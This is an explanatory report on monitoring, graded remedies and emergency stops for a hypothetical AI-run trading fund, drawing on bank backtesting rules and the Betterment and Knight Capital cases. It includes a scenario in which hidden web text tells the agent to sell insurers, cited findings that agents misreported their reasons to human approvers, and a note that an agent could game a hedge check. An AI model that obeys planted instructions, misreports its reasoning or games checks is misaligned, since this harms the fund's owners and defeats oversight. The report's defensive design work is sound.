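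An alarm based on returns is also a poor predictor of future performance. Morgan Stanley Investment Management tested a simple CUSUM on fund managers, using data from 1993 to 2020. Only 52.8% of the managers who set it off failed to recover over the following three years. The company's refinements, which compare a manager with similar ones, raised the accuracy to 59.5%. No outsider has checked the result, and it concerns people rather than AI systems. If AI agents recovered at similar rates, a board that permanently dismissed its agent on this evidence would be wrong nearly half the time.

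Skilled managers can underperform for long periods. Morningstar Magazine (2018) simulated managers who had a 75% chance of beating their benchmark over 15 years. Even among those who did beat it, the longest period of underperformance averaged 115 months.

### Which faults show up in time

The table gives the results for the invented fund if the firm tunes CUSUM separately to each fault and accepts a false alarm every seven years.

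| Fault | Average time to detect from returns | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses its edge | 41 months | $85 million in missed gains |
| It loses 5% a year instead of gaining 5% | 24 months | $100 million |
| It costs the fund an extra $1 million a day | 70 trading days | $70 million |

Losing the edge moves the average daily result by only $0.1 million, or about one thirtieth of a standard deviation. In the example of the agent's decisions, the daily average rose by a full standard deviation. Detection time is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the shift, so a shift 30 times smaller takes about 900 times as long to detect. A better statistical test can't shorten that time much.

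For most faults, the fund therefore needs triggers based on what the agent does. But these don't always give an early warning, and the best evidence on whether they do is discouraging.

Peng studied 2,477 Hyperliquid accounts that later lost more than 70% of their value, comparing the date when trading behaviour deteriorated with the date when the account had fallen 10% from its peak. Signs of deterioration included unusually high leverage and less frequent use of stop orders. Behaviour deteriorated first in only 9% of cases, and 69% of the accounts showed no behavioural warning signs. Where both dates were available, behaviour deteriorated a median of eight days after the fall in value.

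Peng also built a detector and fixed its settings before looking at the test data. It flagged a larger share of stable accounts (4.0%) than of accounts that later collapsed (2.1%). A simple leverage alarm caught 10.5% of the collapses and falsely flagged 7.4% of stable accounts. Similarly, in Peng's earlier work on trading agents that monitored themselves, a drawdown stop outperformed a CUSUM applied to their behaviour.

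These results are a serious objection to relying on gradual changes in behaviour, although the firm has better data, since it knows its agent's exact positions and Peng had to estimate leverage from public trades. Many of the accounts also collapsed after one oversized trade or had been reckless from the start. A test for change can't catch either problem. The fund's fixed $15 million block would stop the oversized order, and a fixed cap on total exposure would stop an agent that always borrows too much.

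Language-model agents may give earlier signs of trouble. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that agents' written plans shifted away from their normal content before the largest drawdown reached its lowest point. But the study covered only a few runs and located each low point in hindsight, so it is unclear how often plans shift when no drawdown follows.

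Behaviour triggers also miss an agent that keeps trading the same way after its edge has gone. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) tested a strategy built on TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google, and found that its returns declined gradually, without a sudden break when Google published the model or its successor. If competitors copy a strategy, the agent's orders may look normal while its profits shrink. The board can detect this only from returns, and has to accept that doing so may take years. This fault mostly costs the fund future gains, so late detection is more tolerable than it would be for an agent that borrows too much.

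The firm should check each agent separately for faults in behaviour. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* reports that 23 of 24 runs stayed within a limit of five open positions, while one breached it for a sustained period. An average across all the runs would have hidden the breach.

### Many triggers at once

A trigger that gives a false alarm on only 1% of days sounds safe, but it has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in a year of 252 trading days. With ten independent triggers of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is:

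1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The fund would then have false alarms on about 24 days a year, and staff would soon learn to dismiss them.

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of triggers. Holm's method, which Peng used to combine three measures of behaviour, is slightly less strict. For each trigger, the firm calculates a p-value, the probability of a reading at least this extreme if the agent is healthy. With three triggers and a total error rate of 1%, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.33%, the next with 0.5% and the largest with 1%, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. If the p-values are 0.2%, 0.6% and 0.9%, only the first counts as an alarm, because the firm stops when it finds that 0.6% is above 0.5%.

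This controls false alarms on one day, but the firm checks its triggers every day. It can use a test whose error rate allows for constant checking, as Peng did, or set a target for the average time between false alarms. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* describes this average as the usual measure, but the actual times vary widely around it. In a simulation by the software vendor SigmaXL, a CUSUM with an average of about 370 readings to the first false alarm had a median of 255. A fund that expects a false alarm every seven years has roughly a 13% chance of one in any given year.

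These corrections should not apply to fixed prohibitions, such as the ban on unapproved accounts. A single attempt to break such a prohibition is enough for suspension, however many other triggers the firm runs.

### Separate levels for tripping and resetting

If a trigger trips and resets at the same or nearly the same level, the fund may repeatedly suspend and restore the agent. Suppose the fund suspends the agent at a 10% drawdown, keeps its holdings and restores the agent when the drawdown shrinks to 9.9%. If the holdings have no average gain or loss, ordinary price movements have an even chance of closing that gap within about 22 minutes of trading. Resetting at 7% instead lengthens that time to about 50 trading days.

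The firm can also require an alarm to persist. Peng's detector fired only after three consecutive four-hour periods. That delay is reasonable for a slow drift in behaviour but far too long for an agent stuck in a loop, sending orders every second.

Automatic resets can fail in other ways. When the firm suspends an agent for trading too fast, its order rate drops to zero and the trigger appears to clear, though nobody has fixed the cause. If the fund has sold everything and holds cash, its drawdown relative to cash will stay at 10%, so the trigger never clears. Reaching the reset level should therefore only allow people to consider restoring the agent, and the further evidence they need depends on the fault.

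A board might instead require the fund to regain its old peak. A manager who earns 5% a year above cash needs two years on average to recover from a 10% drawdown. Landriault and colleagues also point out that counting only drawdowns from a new peak ignores any further falls during the recovery.

The alternative is to measure the next drawdown from the value at which the trigger fired. A healthy agent then trips the 10% trigger every 1.4 years on average, compared with every 3.4 years if it must first regain the peak. A faulty agent can lose another 10% each time it returns, and three such losses compound to 27%. The fund can prevent this by adding a second, looser limit that doesn't reset when the agent returns, such as 20% below the fund's highest value ever.

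## Matching the remedy to the deviation

A 10% drawdown and an attempt to use an unapproved account could both set off alarms at the hypothetical fund, but they call for different remedies because the drawdown is weak evidence of a fault and the attempt is strong evidence. The table lists eight remedies in order of how much authority the agent loses.

| Remedy | What it stops | What keeps running | Main cost | When it makes matters worse |
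|---|---|---|---|---|
| More logging | Nothing | Everything | Staff time | Staff collect records and take no other action |
| Lower limits | Large orders and fast changes | The same strategy in smaller steps | Missed trades | The fund needs to leave a falling market quickly |
| Smaller positions | Part of any further loss | The same decisions with less money | Trading costs and part of the expected gains | Selling is expensive, or only one side of a hedged pair shrinks |
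| Approval before each action | Trades that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Research, proposals and existing positions | About 400 minutes of review a day | Reviewers approve out of habit |
| Close-only mode | New and larger positions | Trades that reduce existing positions | Missed purchases | The fund needs a hedge, or the faulty orders are sales |
| Freeze on new orders | Everyone's new orders, including people's | Existing positions | Usually less than $0.1 million a day | A linked trade is half finished |
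| Withdrawal of all authority | Everything the agent does, including messages and transfers | Existing positions, under the fallback | Up to $0.1 million a day in expected gains, plus staff | Nobody else understands the positions |
| Replacement | The old system, permanently | Existing positions, under a new system | Testing, and perhaps a rebuilt portfolio | The old system was healthy, or the new one has the same fault |

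This order doesn't rank the remedies by their danger to the fund. During a freeze, the agent can still read and make proposals, but nobody can adjust the portfolio. A full withdrawal is harsher because the agent can do nothing, but it may be safer than a freeze in a falling market because the fallback can trade.

### Limits, positions and approvals

Lowering the agent's limits restricts its future trades, but can also delay reducing the positions the fund already holds. If the board halves the daily ceiling to $12.5 million and sales count towards it, the agent needs four days instead of two to sell a $50 million holding.

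Halving every position would cut the fund's yearly volatility from $50 million to $25 million and its expected gain from $25 million to $12.5 million. At a trading cost of 1%, selling half the portfolio would cost $2.5 million, and buying it back later would cost about the same. Before those costs, the Sharpe ratio would stay at 0.5, because the agent would make the same choices with less money. Smaller positions therefore help when the fund has become too risky, but do little about an agent that has started to choose badly.

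Approvals have problems besides the workload. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have broken a rule before it reaches the approval step, and that someone can lead it to do so through steps that each look harmless. If the agent emails the fund's planned trades to an outsider, a person who reviews only orders won't notice. An approval can even do harm if the agent misreports its reasons, as the models in Onyame and colleagues' experiment usually did, because a person's approval then makes a bad trade look sound.

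Removing a single permission can avoid much of this work. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with regulated settings, argues that an agent with less power to cause harm may need less supervision. If the agent's judgement looks poor only on bank shares, the fund can ban it from buying them and let its other trades through without review. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls a similar step "narrow" and notes that the change must reach every system that enforces permissions. For the fund, the change must also cover the credentials of any helper agents.

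Developers seem to use approvals less than automated checks. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied 35 people who build AI agents. Seven had made users confirm or revise the agent's actions, while 14 had added checks on whether the agent completed its tasks correctly. The sample is small and covers agents in general, so it is weak evidence about trading firms.

### When close-only mode adds risk

In close-only mode, the firm's software accepts an order only if it shrinks an existing position. Suppose the fund holds $80 million of bank shares that could fall by 25%, a loss of $20 million. Selling short $60 million of a bank ETF would offset $15 million of that loss if the ETF also fell by 25%. But a short sale opens a new position, so a strict close-only rule would block it. To reduce its risk, the fund would have to sell the bank shares themselves, which may be slower and more expensive.

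The close-only rule can also allow orders that increase risk. For example, a dollar-neutral fund might own $100 million of shares and have sold another $100 million short. In close-only mode, its agent could sell $60 million of the shares it owns and leave the short positions alone. Every order would shrink a position, but the fund, which started with almost no net exposure to the market, would now lose about $6 million if the market rose by 10%.

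A better rule is to judge an order by its effect on the whole portfolio. The software could accept a hedge that reduces the estimated loss in several scenarios, such as a fall in share prices and a rise in interest rates. A person should still approve each hedge, because an agent can learn to pass this test while taking risks the test doesn't measure.

The software must also count unfilled orders. If the fund owns 10,000 shares and the agent sends two orders to sell 10,000 each, each order looks like a reduction on its own, but if both fill, the fund will be 10,000 shares short.

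### How bank rules withdraw trust in a model

Research on AI agents offers designs for graded remedies but little evidence about how well they work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent whose behaviour gets worse should lose authority in proportion, through a narrower scope, lower limits or extra approvals, but the paper didn't test this part of the design. Bank regulation has a much longer record, as the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has had a standard since 1996 for reducing trust in a bank's risk model step by step.

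Banks must hold capital, money from shareholders and others that can absorb losses, against their trading risks. A bank may calculate part of this requirement with its own model, which tempts it to choose one that understates risk. Supervisors therefore compare the model's daily VaR with the bank's results. A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception, and an accurate 99% VaR model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days.

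The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Application guidance* sorts the number of exceptions into green, yellow (amber in later rules) and red zones. The bank multiplies its risk measure by a factor that rises with the number of exceptions. The original rules started this factor at 3 and applied it to VaR. Later rules start it at 1.5 and apply it to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days.

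| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Original multiplier | Later multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

In both versions, a bank that moves from green to red must hold a third more capital for the same measured risk.

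The size of the first step depends on the suspected error. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, which suggests the supposed 99% VaR covers only 98% of days. On a normal distribution, a true 99% VaR is about 1.14 times as large, and 3 × 1.14 is roughly 3.4. The invented fund could use the same reasoning to reduce its positions. If its true VaR appears to be 14% higher than reported, cutting every position by about 12% brings the true risk back to the reported level.

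The zones can't reliably separate good models from bad ones. The Committee calculated how often models of different quality would land in each zone, assuming exceptions on different days are independent.

| True exception rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

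An accurate model has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone in a given year. A model with twice the proper exception rate stays in it almost half the time, and one with three times the proper rate stays about 13% of the time. No single threshold keeps both false alarms and missed faults rare, so the Committee chose three zones.

In the yellow zone, the supervisor normally raises the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The response also depends on what caused the exceptions, which may be a basic error (such as dividing by 250 instead of 225), a model that is too crude, bad luck or an unusual market, or trades made during the day. Basic errors are potentially the most serious, and a supervisor may forbid a bank to use a model with severe ones. In the red zone, the Committee wants the increase to be automatic except in the most extraordinary circumstances.

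These rules require banks to hold more capital against the risk in a model, but they don't stop anyone from trading. A bank in the red zone can keep its positions and open new ones if it has enough capital. The formal count also happens only once a quarter, and the fund's agent would make about 2,500 decisions in that time. A fund can borrow the graded structure but needs to act much faster.

### Tests for a single trading desk

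The original zones applied to the bank as a whole, so a good desk's results could hide a bad one's. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* (January 2023 version) adds tests for each trading desk. A desk loses permission to use the internal model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. For that desk, the bank must then use the standardised approach, a formula that regulators set. A day also counts as an exception if the bank can't calculate that day's VaR or its profit or loss.

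The desk limits are lenient. According to the Committee's probability table, a model with a true exception rate of 5% has about a 52% chance of staying at 12 exceptions or fewer.

A second test doesn't depend on large losses. Each day, the bank uses the desk's risk model to calculate the gain or loss on the previous day's positions from actual price moves, and compares it with the change in value from its full pricing systems. Over 250 days it then calculates two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures how similarly the two series rank the days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A KS statistic of 0.12 means that, at some level of profit or loss, one series has 30 more days at or below that level than the other.

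| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk uses the internal model |
| Amber | Between green and red | Between green and red | It uses the model, and the bank pays a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | It must use the standardised approach |

The surcharge is a fraction of the gap between the standardised requirement and the model's lower one, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision explains in a related chapter. A desk that falls into the red zone can't use the model again until it reaches green and meets the limit on exceptions over the previous 12 months. Recovering to amber isn't enough. If the desks that still qualify account for less than 10% of the bank's market-risk capital, the whole bank loses permission to use internal models.

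For an AI-run fund, the closest equivalent is to compare the risk the agent reports for its trades with the firm's independent calculation. A growing gap is a reason to reduce the agent's authority, even in a profitable year. The fund also needs a simpler fallback method prepared in advance, as banks have in the standardised approach, because without one it may hesitate to withdraw the agent's authority at all.

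### Betterment's pause after the Brexit vote

Betterment, an American robo-adviser (a firm that manages clients' money largely by algorithm), froze trading for all its clients on 24 June 2016, the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union. It managed $4.8 billion at the time, according to Reuters' *Robo adviser Betterment suspended trading during Brexit upheaval*. Its clients had separate accounts, not shares in a pool, but the firm controlled when all of them could trade.

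The pause began when the market opened at 9:30 and ended at about 11:45 or noon, depending on the report. Betterment never traded in the first half hour, so the decision added at most about two hours to its usual delay. The firm told Financial Planning, in *After trading halt, Betterment suffers its own Brexit shock*, that it had monitored bid-ask spreads (the gap between buying and selling prices), the presence of market makers, and whether prices were settling down. It resumed trading once conditions looked normal and processed the waiting transactions. People at the firm had paused trading because they decided the market was too expensive to trade in, not because the algorithm had malfunctioned.

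Financial advisers who used Betterment's platform were among the angriest critics. Michael Kitces, whose adviser network used the platform, said advisers had to tell clients that they couldn't sell because Betterment wouldn't let them. He also asked why the pause had lasted until nearly noon when most of the fall came in the first half hour. Rival firms kept trading. SigFig's chief executive told InvestmentNews that a firm should halt only when trades aren't going through properly, which wasn't the case that day (*Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy*, 2016).

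Betterment's communication about the delay also drew complaints. ThinkAdvisor's *Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote* (2016) reported that the firm had emailed clients, but later accounts said it had told only advisers. The later accounts are more credible. Betterment's spokesman told Financial Planning that retail clients had received no notice because they relied on the firm to make daily investment decisions for them.

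Betterment defended the pause by saying that it had a legal duty to act in its clients' interests and to seek good prices for them. It said that it gained nothing from the delay, that its clients were long-term investors, and that its usual morning delay had protected them in the sudden crash of August 2015. The client agreement also included a warning that access might be limited in volatile markets. But CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) observed that the agreement didn't specify what would start or end a suspension. In a poll of 644 readers for that article, 66% said that advisers should never limit clients' trading without permission. The respondents chose to take part, and the question was about clients' trading in general, so the poll is weak evidence of whether Betterment's pause was wise.

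Neither side in the press dispute gave figures for spreads that morning or for clients' results, so it is hard to judge whether the pause saved money. The objection to its design is stronger, because Betterment used one control to stop both its own automated trading and its clients' orders. Wide spreads justified advising a client who urgently wanted to sell to wait, but not blocking the order. The hypothetical fund should be able to freeze the agent's trades without refusing owners' withdrawal requests.

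Disclosure rules have since become clearer. In 2017, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on what robo-advisers should tell clients. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs In on Robo Advisers Disclosure Suitability and Compliance Obligations*, this includes when the firm might override its algorithm, for example by halting trading in a stressed market.

### Choosing by cause as well as severity

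The invented fund can choose a remedy based on both the size of the danger and its likely cause. In the table below, a fault is minor if it could plausibly cost less than $1 million before anyone investigates, serious if it could cost between $1 million and $7.3 million (the fund's one-day VaR), and severe if it could cost more or if money could leave the pool. A real board would set its own thresholds.

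| Likely cause | Minor | Serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market moved and the agent kept to its mandate | More logging | Lower limits | Smaller positions, if the board agrees |
| Prices or other data are wrong | Approval for trades that rely on them | Freeze until another source supplies good data | Withdrawal, with a fallback that uses other data |
| The agent decides differently from before | Lower limits | Close-only mode, with a person approving hedges | Withdrawal, with an earlier version or a simple rule in charge |
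| The agent broke a rule or hid its reasons | Approval before each action | Withdrawal | Withdrawal, then replacement |
| Someone planted instructions or stole credentials | Withdrawal | Withdrawal | Withdrawal, and the custodian blocks transfers |
| Nobody knows yet | Approval before each action | Close-only mode, or a freeze if the suspect trades are sales | Freeze for up to an hour, then withdrawal |

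When a market move causes the deviation, the remedies are mild because the agent may be working as intended. Planted instructions call for withdrawing the agent's authority even when the likely loss is small, because nobody knows what other instructions the agent was given in the same text.

Suppose that by 10:40 one morning the agent has made 14 decisions instead of the usual seven or so. Eleven are sales of insurance shares, and the risk officer doesn't know why. The fund's daily trading limit would stop the agent at $50 million, so if the shares turned out to be worth 10% more than their sale price, the fund could lose up to $5 million. Because the fault is serious and its cause is unknown, the officer freezes all orders rather than using close-only mode, which would let the sales continue.

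Staff then look for the cause. They give the agent 30 saved market situations, and it decides differently in three of them, the usual number, so the supplier probably hasn't changed the model. Prices from a second data supplier match the fund's own. At 11:15, staff find in the gateway's document record that the agent had read a web page with hidden text telling AI systems to sell insurers.

The possible loss is still $5 million, but the cause is now planted instructions, so the officer withdraws all of the agent's authority. The fallback takes over, and the freeze ends after 35 minutes. If staff had found a stale price feed instead, the freeze would have continued until they had good prices, and the agent could have kept its authority.

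### Automatic escalation

Under automatic escalation, software applies a harsher remedy when alarms accumulate or nobody responds to them. At Citigroup, the covering desk escalated no alerts. A rule that stopped the trades after a few minutes without a response wouldn't have needed anyone there to act. A rule written in advance also makes it harder for the trading team to argue for one more day. The Basel Committee defends its zones on similar grounds, preferring a clear but imperfect framework to one that relies purely on judgement.

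The best evidence on the other side comes from March 2020, when the pandemic hit financial markets. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, found that nine systemically important US banks had 57 exceptions in total in the first quarter, an average of 6.3 each. An accurate model should have had fewer than one. The researchers also tested simple alternative models on a mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds, and even the best of these, which updated its volatility estimate every day, had six exceptions. The banks' high counts therefore do not necessarily mean that their models were poor.

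Without intervention, the rising multipliers would have added $3.3 billion to banks' capital requirements, or about 9% of the resulting total for market risk. US regulators feared that banks would respond by trading and lending less in the middle of a crisis. They first let banks keep their multipliers from the end of 2019 and told them that finding the root cause of the exceptions might take more time, according to the *Market Risk FAQ* of the OCC, which supervises national banks. After investigating, they excluded every exception from 6 to 27 March but kept counting those outside that window, which mostly came from month-end valuation adjustments or risks specific to one bank. UK regulators also offered temporary relief, which the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) justified on the same grounds.

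Abboud and colleagues worked at the Federal Reserve, so they were assessing their own institution's decision, and outsiders can't check the confidential bank data behind much of their analysis. But the benchmark models, which use public prices, support the claim that the market caused most of the exceptions. The episode also shows that counting alarms can overstate the evidence, since six exceptions caused by one shock are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

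The largest banks made money in March 2020 despite their exceptions, which came from losses on positions held over from the previous day. Profits on new trades more than covered those losses. A similar rule could suspend the fund's agent for losses on old positions while it was making up those losses through sensible new trades.

As with drawdown triggers, the cost of a false alarm depends on the remedy. Suppose the fund sold its whole portfolio whenever the agent had five VaR exceptions in a year. Even in calm markets, a healthy agent would have a 10.8% chance of triggering that rule. Selling and rebuilding the portfolio costs about $10 million, so these false alarms would cost about $1.1 million a year on average. If five exceptions led only to a one-day review with the holdings intact, the average would be about $11,000 a year.

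The fund should therefore automate remedies that are quick and easy to reverse, and leave those that are hard to reverse to people. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), which concerns agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed routines, has a useful version of this split. A move towards less autonomy needs no authorisation, but a person must approve each move towards more.

For the invented fund, an alarm about a serious fault could lower the agent's limits at once. If nobody responded within five minutes, the software would block new positions, and after ten more minutes it would freeze the agent's orders and call the fallback manager. It would never sell the portfolio by itself, because selling could turn a false alarm into a real loss, particularly if other funds were selling for the same reason. Alarms with the same cause would count as one. During a market-wide shock, the board could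 cancel an escalation only if it recorded its reasons and set an end date for the exemption.

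## Carrying out the stop

At 11:15, the invented fund's risk officer withdraws all of the agent's authority after learning that it has read planted instructions. The freeze at 10:40 had already blocked new orders, but the agent may still have older orders waiting at an exchange, an open login at a broker, a helper agent at work and a payment scheduled for the afternoon. Staff have to deal with each of these in the right sequence.

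### The procedure

1. Block new orders at the gateway, and ask every broker to block them too. An agent that can still trade may replace each order that staff cancel. The fallback manager should hear about the stop at this point, because somebody has to watch the portfolio.
2. Cancel resting orders, meaning orders that are waiting at an exchange for a particular price. Staff should treat each one as live until the broker confirms the cancellation.
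3. Revoke the agent's credentials and close its live sessions. Changing a password may leave an existing login open, so staff have to do both.
4. Shut down the agent, then its helpers, then any scheduled program that would restart them. If staff start with the helpers, the agent may create new ones.
5. Cancel standing instructions and scheduled transfers that the agent set up. A broker's algorithm that is selling a large holding over the whole day will carry on after the agent has lost its login.
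6. Reconcile positions and cash with the brokers and the custodian.
7. Preserve the logs, along with the agent's instructions, stored notes and model version, before anyone repairs or rebuilds the system.
8. Notify the board, the model supplier and, where the rules require it, the regulator and the fund's owners.

Step 2 can remove protection the fund was relying on, such as an order to sell a share if it falls to $40. *Axient* (2026), a design for on-chain markets in which people bet on events with borrowed money, does not count an order as protection after a pause begins if the pause will cancel that order. The invented fund should cancel every order in this case, because the agent may have placed some of its "protective" orders after reading the planted text. Staff then give the fallback manager a list of the lost protections.

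Reconciliation matters because orders can still fill before a cancellation reaches the exchange. Suppose the agent had a resting order to sell 20,000 insurance shares, and 6,000 sold before the cancellation arrived. If the fallback manager then sells the whole holding shown in an old record, the fund will end up 6,000 shares short. The custodian's records won't yet show the day's trades as settled, so staff have to use the brokers' records for those and the custodian's for older holdings.

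The logs need to be good enough for an outsider to check. Stephen T (2026), an independent specialist in financial crime who responded to the FSB's consultation, recommends records that identify the agent, reveal any tampering, use synchronised clocks and don't rely solely on the supplier's word. Synchronisation matters because, if the gateway's clock runs three seconds behind the broker's, an order sent before the block can appear to have got through after it.

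### Keeping the control outside the agent

The simplest stop would be a message telling the agent to stop trading, but a language-model agent would read that message as more text, alongside the hidden text that told it to sell insurers, and might follow either. A stop function inside the agent's own program may never run if the program freezes or gets stuck in a loop. An agent with access to its own files might also change the function.

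Researchers and AI developers who met in Singapore in May 2026 included interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents. It means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls they use. Developers should therefore build shutdown controls as privileges of the surrounding system, outside the agent's reasoning loop. Reversal is the hardest part for a fund, because the fund usually can't undo a completed trade and has to make an opposite trade at whatever price is available.

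For the invented fund, the gateway is the natural place for the control. If the gateway holds the brokers' credentials and the agent never sees them, staff can cut the agent off without its cooperation. The gateway can also require a separate monitor to renew the agent's permission every ten seconds. If the monitor crashes, the permission lapses and new orders stop automatically. An unreliable monitor would cause needless pauses, but a short pause does this fund little harm.

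The people who run the gateway also need to protect its settings. Stephen T recommends that firms be able to detect a change to an agent's limits as easily as a breach of them. The same limits should apply on every route to the market, because an agent, or someone manipulating it, may find the route with the weakest controls.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in software that used no AI. The SEC describes the case in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted as a settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

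The fault was in SMARS, a router that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to trading venues. On 27 July, Knight began installing new code on SMARS's eight servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, but a technician missed the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

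That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. But in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and never retested Power Peg.

On 1 August, 212 parent orders with the flag reached the eighth server. The server sent child orders continuously, however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered the parent orders as complete, but that information didn't reach SMARS. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and another $3.15 billion sold short.

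Between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, a Knight system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of that kind when they arrived.

Several controls could have limited the damage. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped orders when the account exceeded it. If the new positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Knight's main risk monitor depended on people watching it, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Another Knight trading group did have strategies that shut down automatically after large losses.

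Staff tried to find and fix the fault while SMARS was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because those servers still held Power Peg, and the flagged orders now activated it there too.

Returning to an earlier version was reasonable, and it may be the right repair for an AI agent that goes wrong after an update. Knight's mistake was to try it while the system was still connected to the market. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting SMARS would also have stopped valid customer orders, which may have made staff reluctant. But if the positions grew at an even pace, disconnecting after one minute would have limited them to about $148 million instead of $6.65 billion.

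Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule, according to the SEC's press release (2013).

### What a delay costs

The exposure that an agent adds before a stop takes effect is:

added exposure = orders per second × average order size × delay in seconds

Suppose a fault makes the invented fund's agent send ten $50,000 orders a second, adding $500,000 of exposure each second. A language model usually answers too slowly to make ten separate decisions a second, but a program the agent has written, or software that keeps resending the same order, could easily reach that rate.

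| Delay | Normal pace, every order at the $5 million maximum | Faulty agent, daily ceiling working | Faulty agent, no working ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Less than $0.01 million on average | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 1 minute | $0.5 million on average | $25 million | $30 million |
| 45 minutes | $23 million on average | $25 million | $1.35 billion |

The agent would reach its daily ceiling of $25 million after 50 seconds, and further orders would wait for a person's approval. If the ceiling works, stopping the agent after 45 minutes is no worse than stopping it after one minute. If the ceiling fails, the agent could trade 2.7 times the fund's assets in 45 minutes, though if all the orders were purchases, the broker would probably stop it sooner by refusing to lend. The fund needs a fast stop mainly because ceilings can fail, as Citigroup's control on repeated orders did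 in 2021.

Knight's loss was about 7% of its exposure, meaning the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, the faulty agent would cost the fund $35,000 after a second, $2.1 million after a minute and, with no ceiling, about $95 million after 45 minutes. The two smaller figures are probably too high, because Knight's enormous orders moved prices against it.

### Brokerages, custodians and smart contracts

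How staff carry out the stop depends on who holds the assets.

| | Brokerage account | Fund with an independent custodian | On-chain treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stop trades | The broker disables the agent's access | The gateway and every broker block orders | Key holders pause the contract or remove the agent's permission |
| To stop payments | The same broker blocks withdrawals | The custodian rejects the agent's instructions | A pause, a spending limit or a time delay |
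| Who can confirm the holdings | The broker | The brokers and the custodian together | Anyone who reads the blockchain |
| Main weakness | Everything depends on one firm's response | One of the parties may not act in time | Nobody can use a control that the contract lacks |

A brokerage account is the easiest to stop, because one firm controls both the trading and the cash. An independent custodian makes the procedure longer but prevents a thief who has taken over the agent's trading access from withdrawing the money.

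A smart contract does only what its code allows, so an on-chain treasury needs its controls in place before an agent receives a key. A pause role lets named key holders switch off some or all of the contract's functions. A spending limit blocks payments that would exceed a set total. A time delay holds a large payment in a queue, where key holders can cancel it.

Suppose a treasury limits its agent to paying out $5 million in any 24 hours and delays every payment above $1 million by a day. A thief with the agent's key could take at most $5 million in the first day, in payments of $1 million or less. But if key holders have to wait 48 hours to remove the agent's permission, it can keep acting for two days after they decide to stop it. A delay should therefore apply to giving the agent more power but not to taking power away.

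A pause also has to reach every part of the system that can add risk. *Axient* warns that pausing one module can leave risky functions available in another, so its design pauses them together and keeps the functions that reduce risk running. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compared emergency measures across 705 crypto exploits. Measures that affected only certain accounts or features contained the damage at least as well as those that stopped a whole protocol or network, and were slightly faster at the median. This suggests that a treasury can pause its agent without freezing its owners' withdrawals, though it doesn't prove that narrow pauses work better, because the incidents differed in other ways too.

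Elem and Talmon also describe a way to block harmful transactions before they happen. On Linea, a blockchain network, the operator can simulate each transaction and drop any that would break a rule the protocol has registered. They say the method has no false positives by construction, which is true only if the rule is right. A rule against paying out more than 5% of a treasury at once would also block a legitimate payment of 6%.

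### Kelp DAO's 46 minutes

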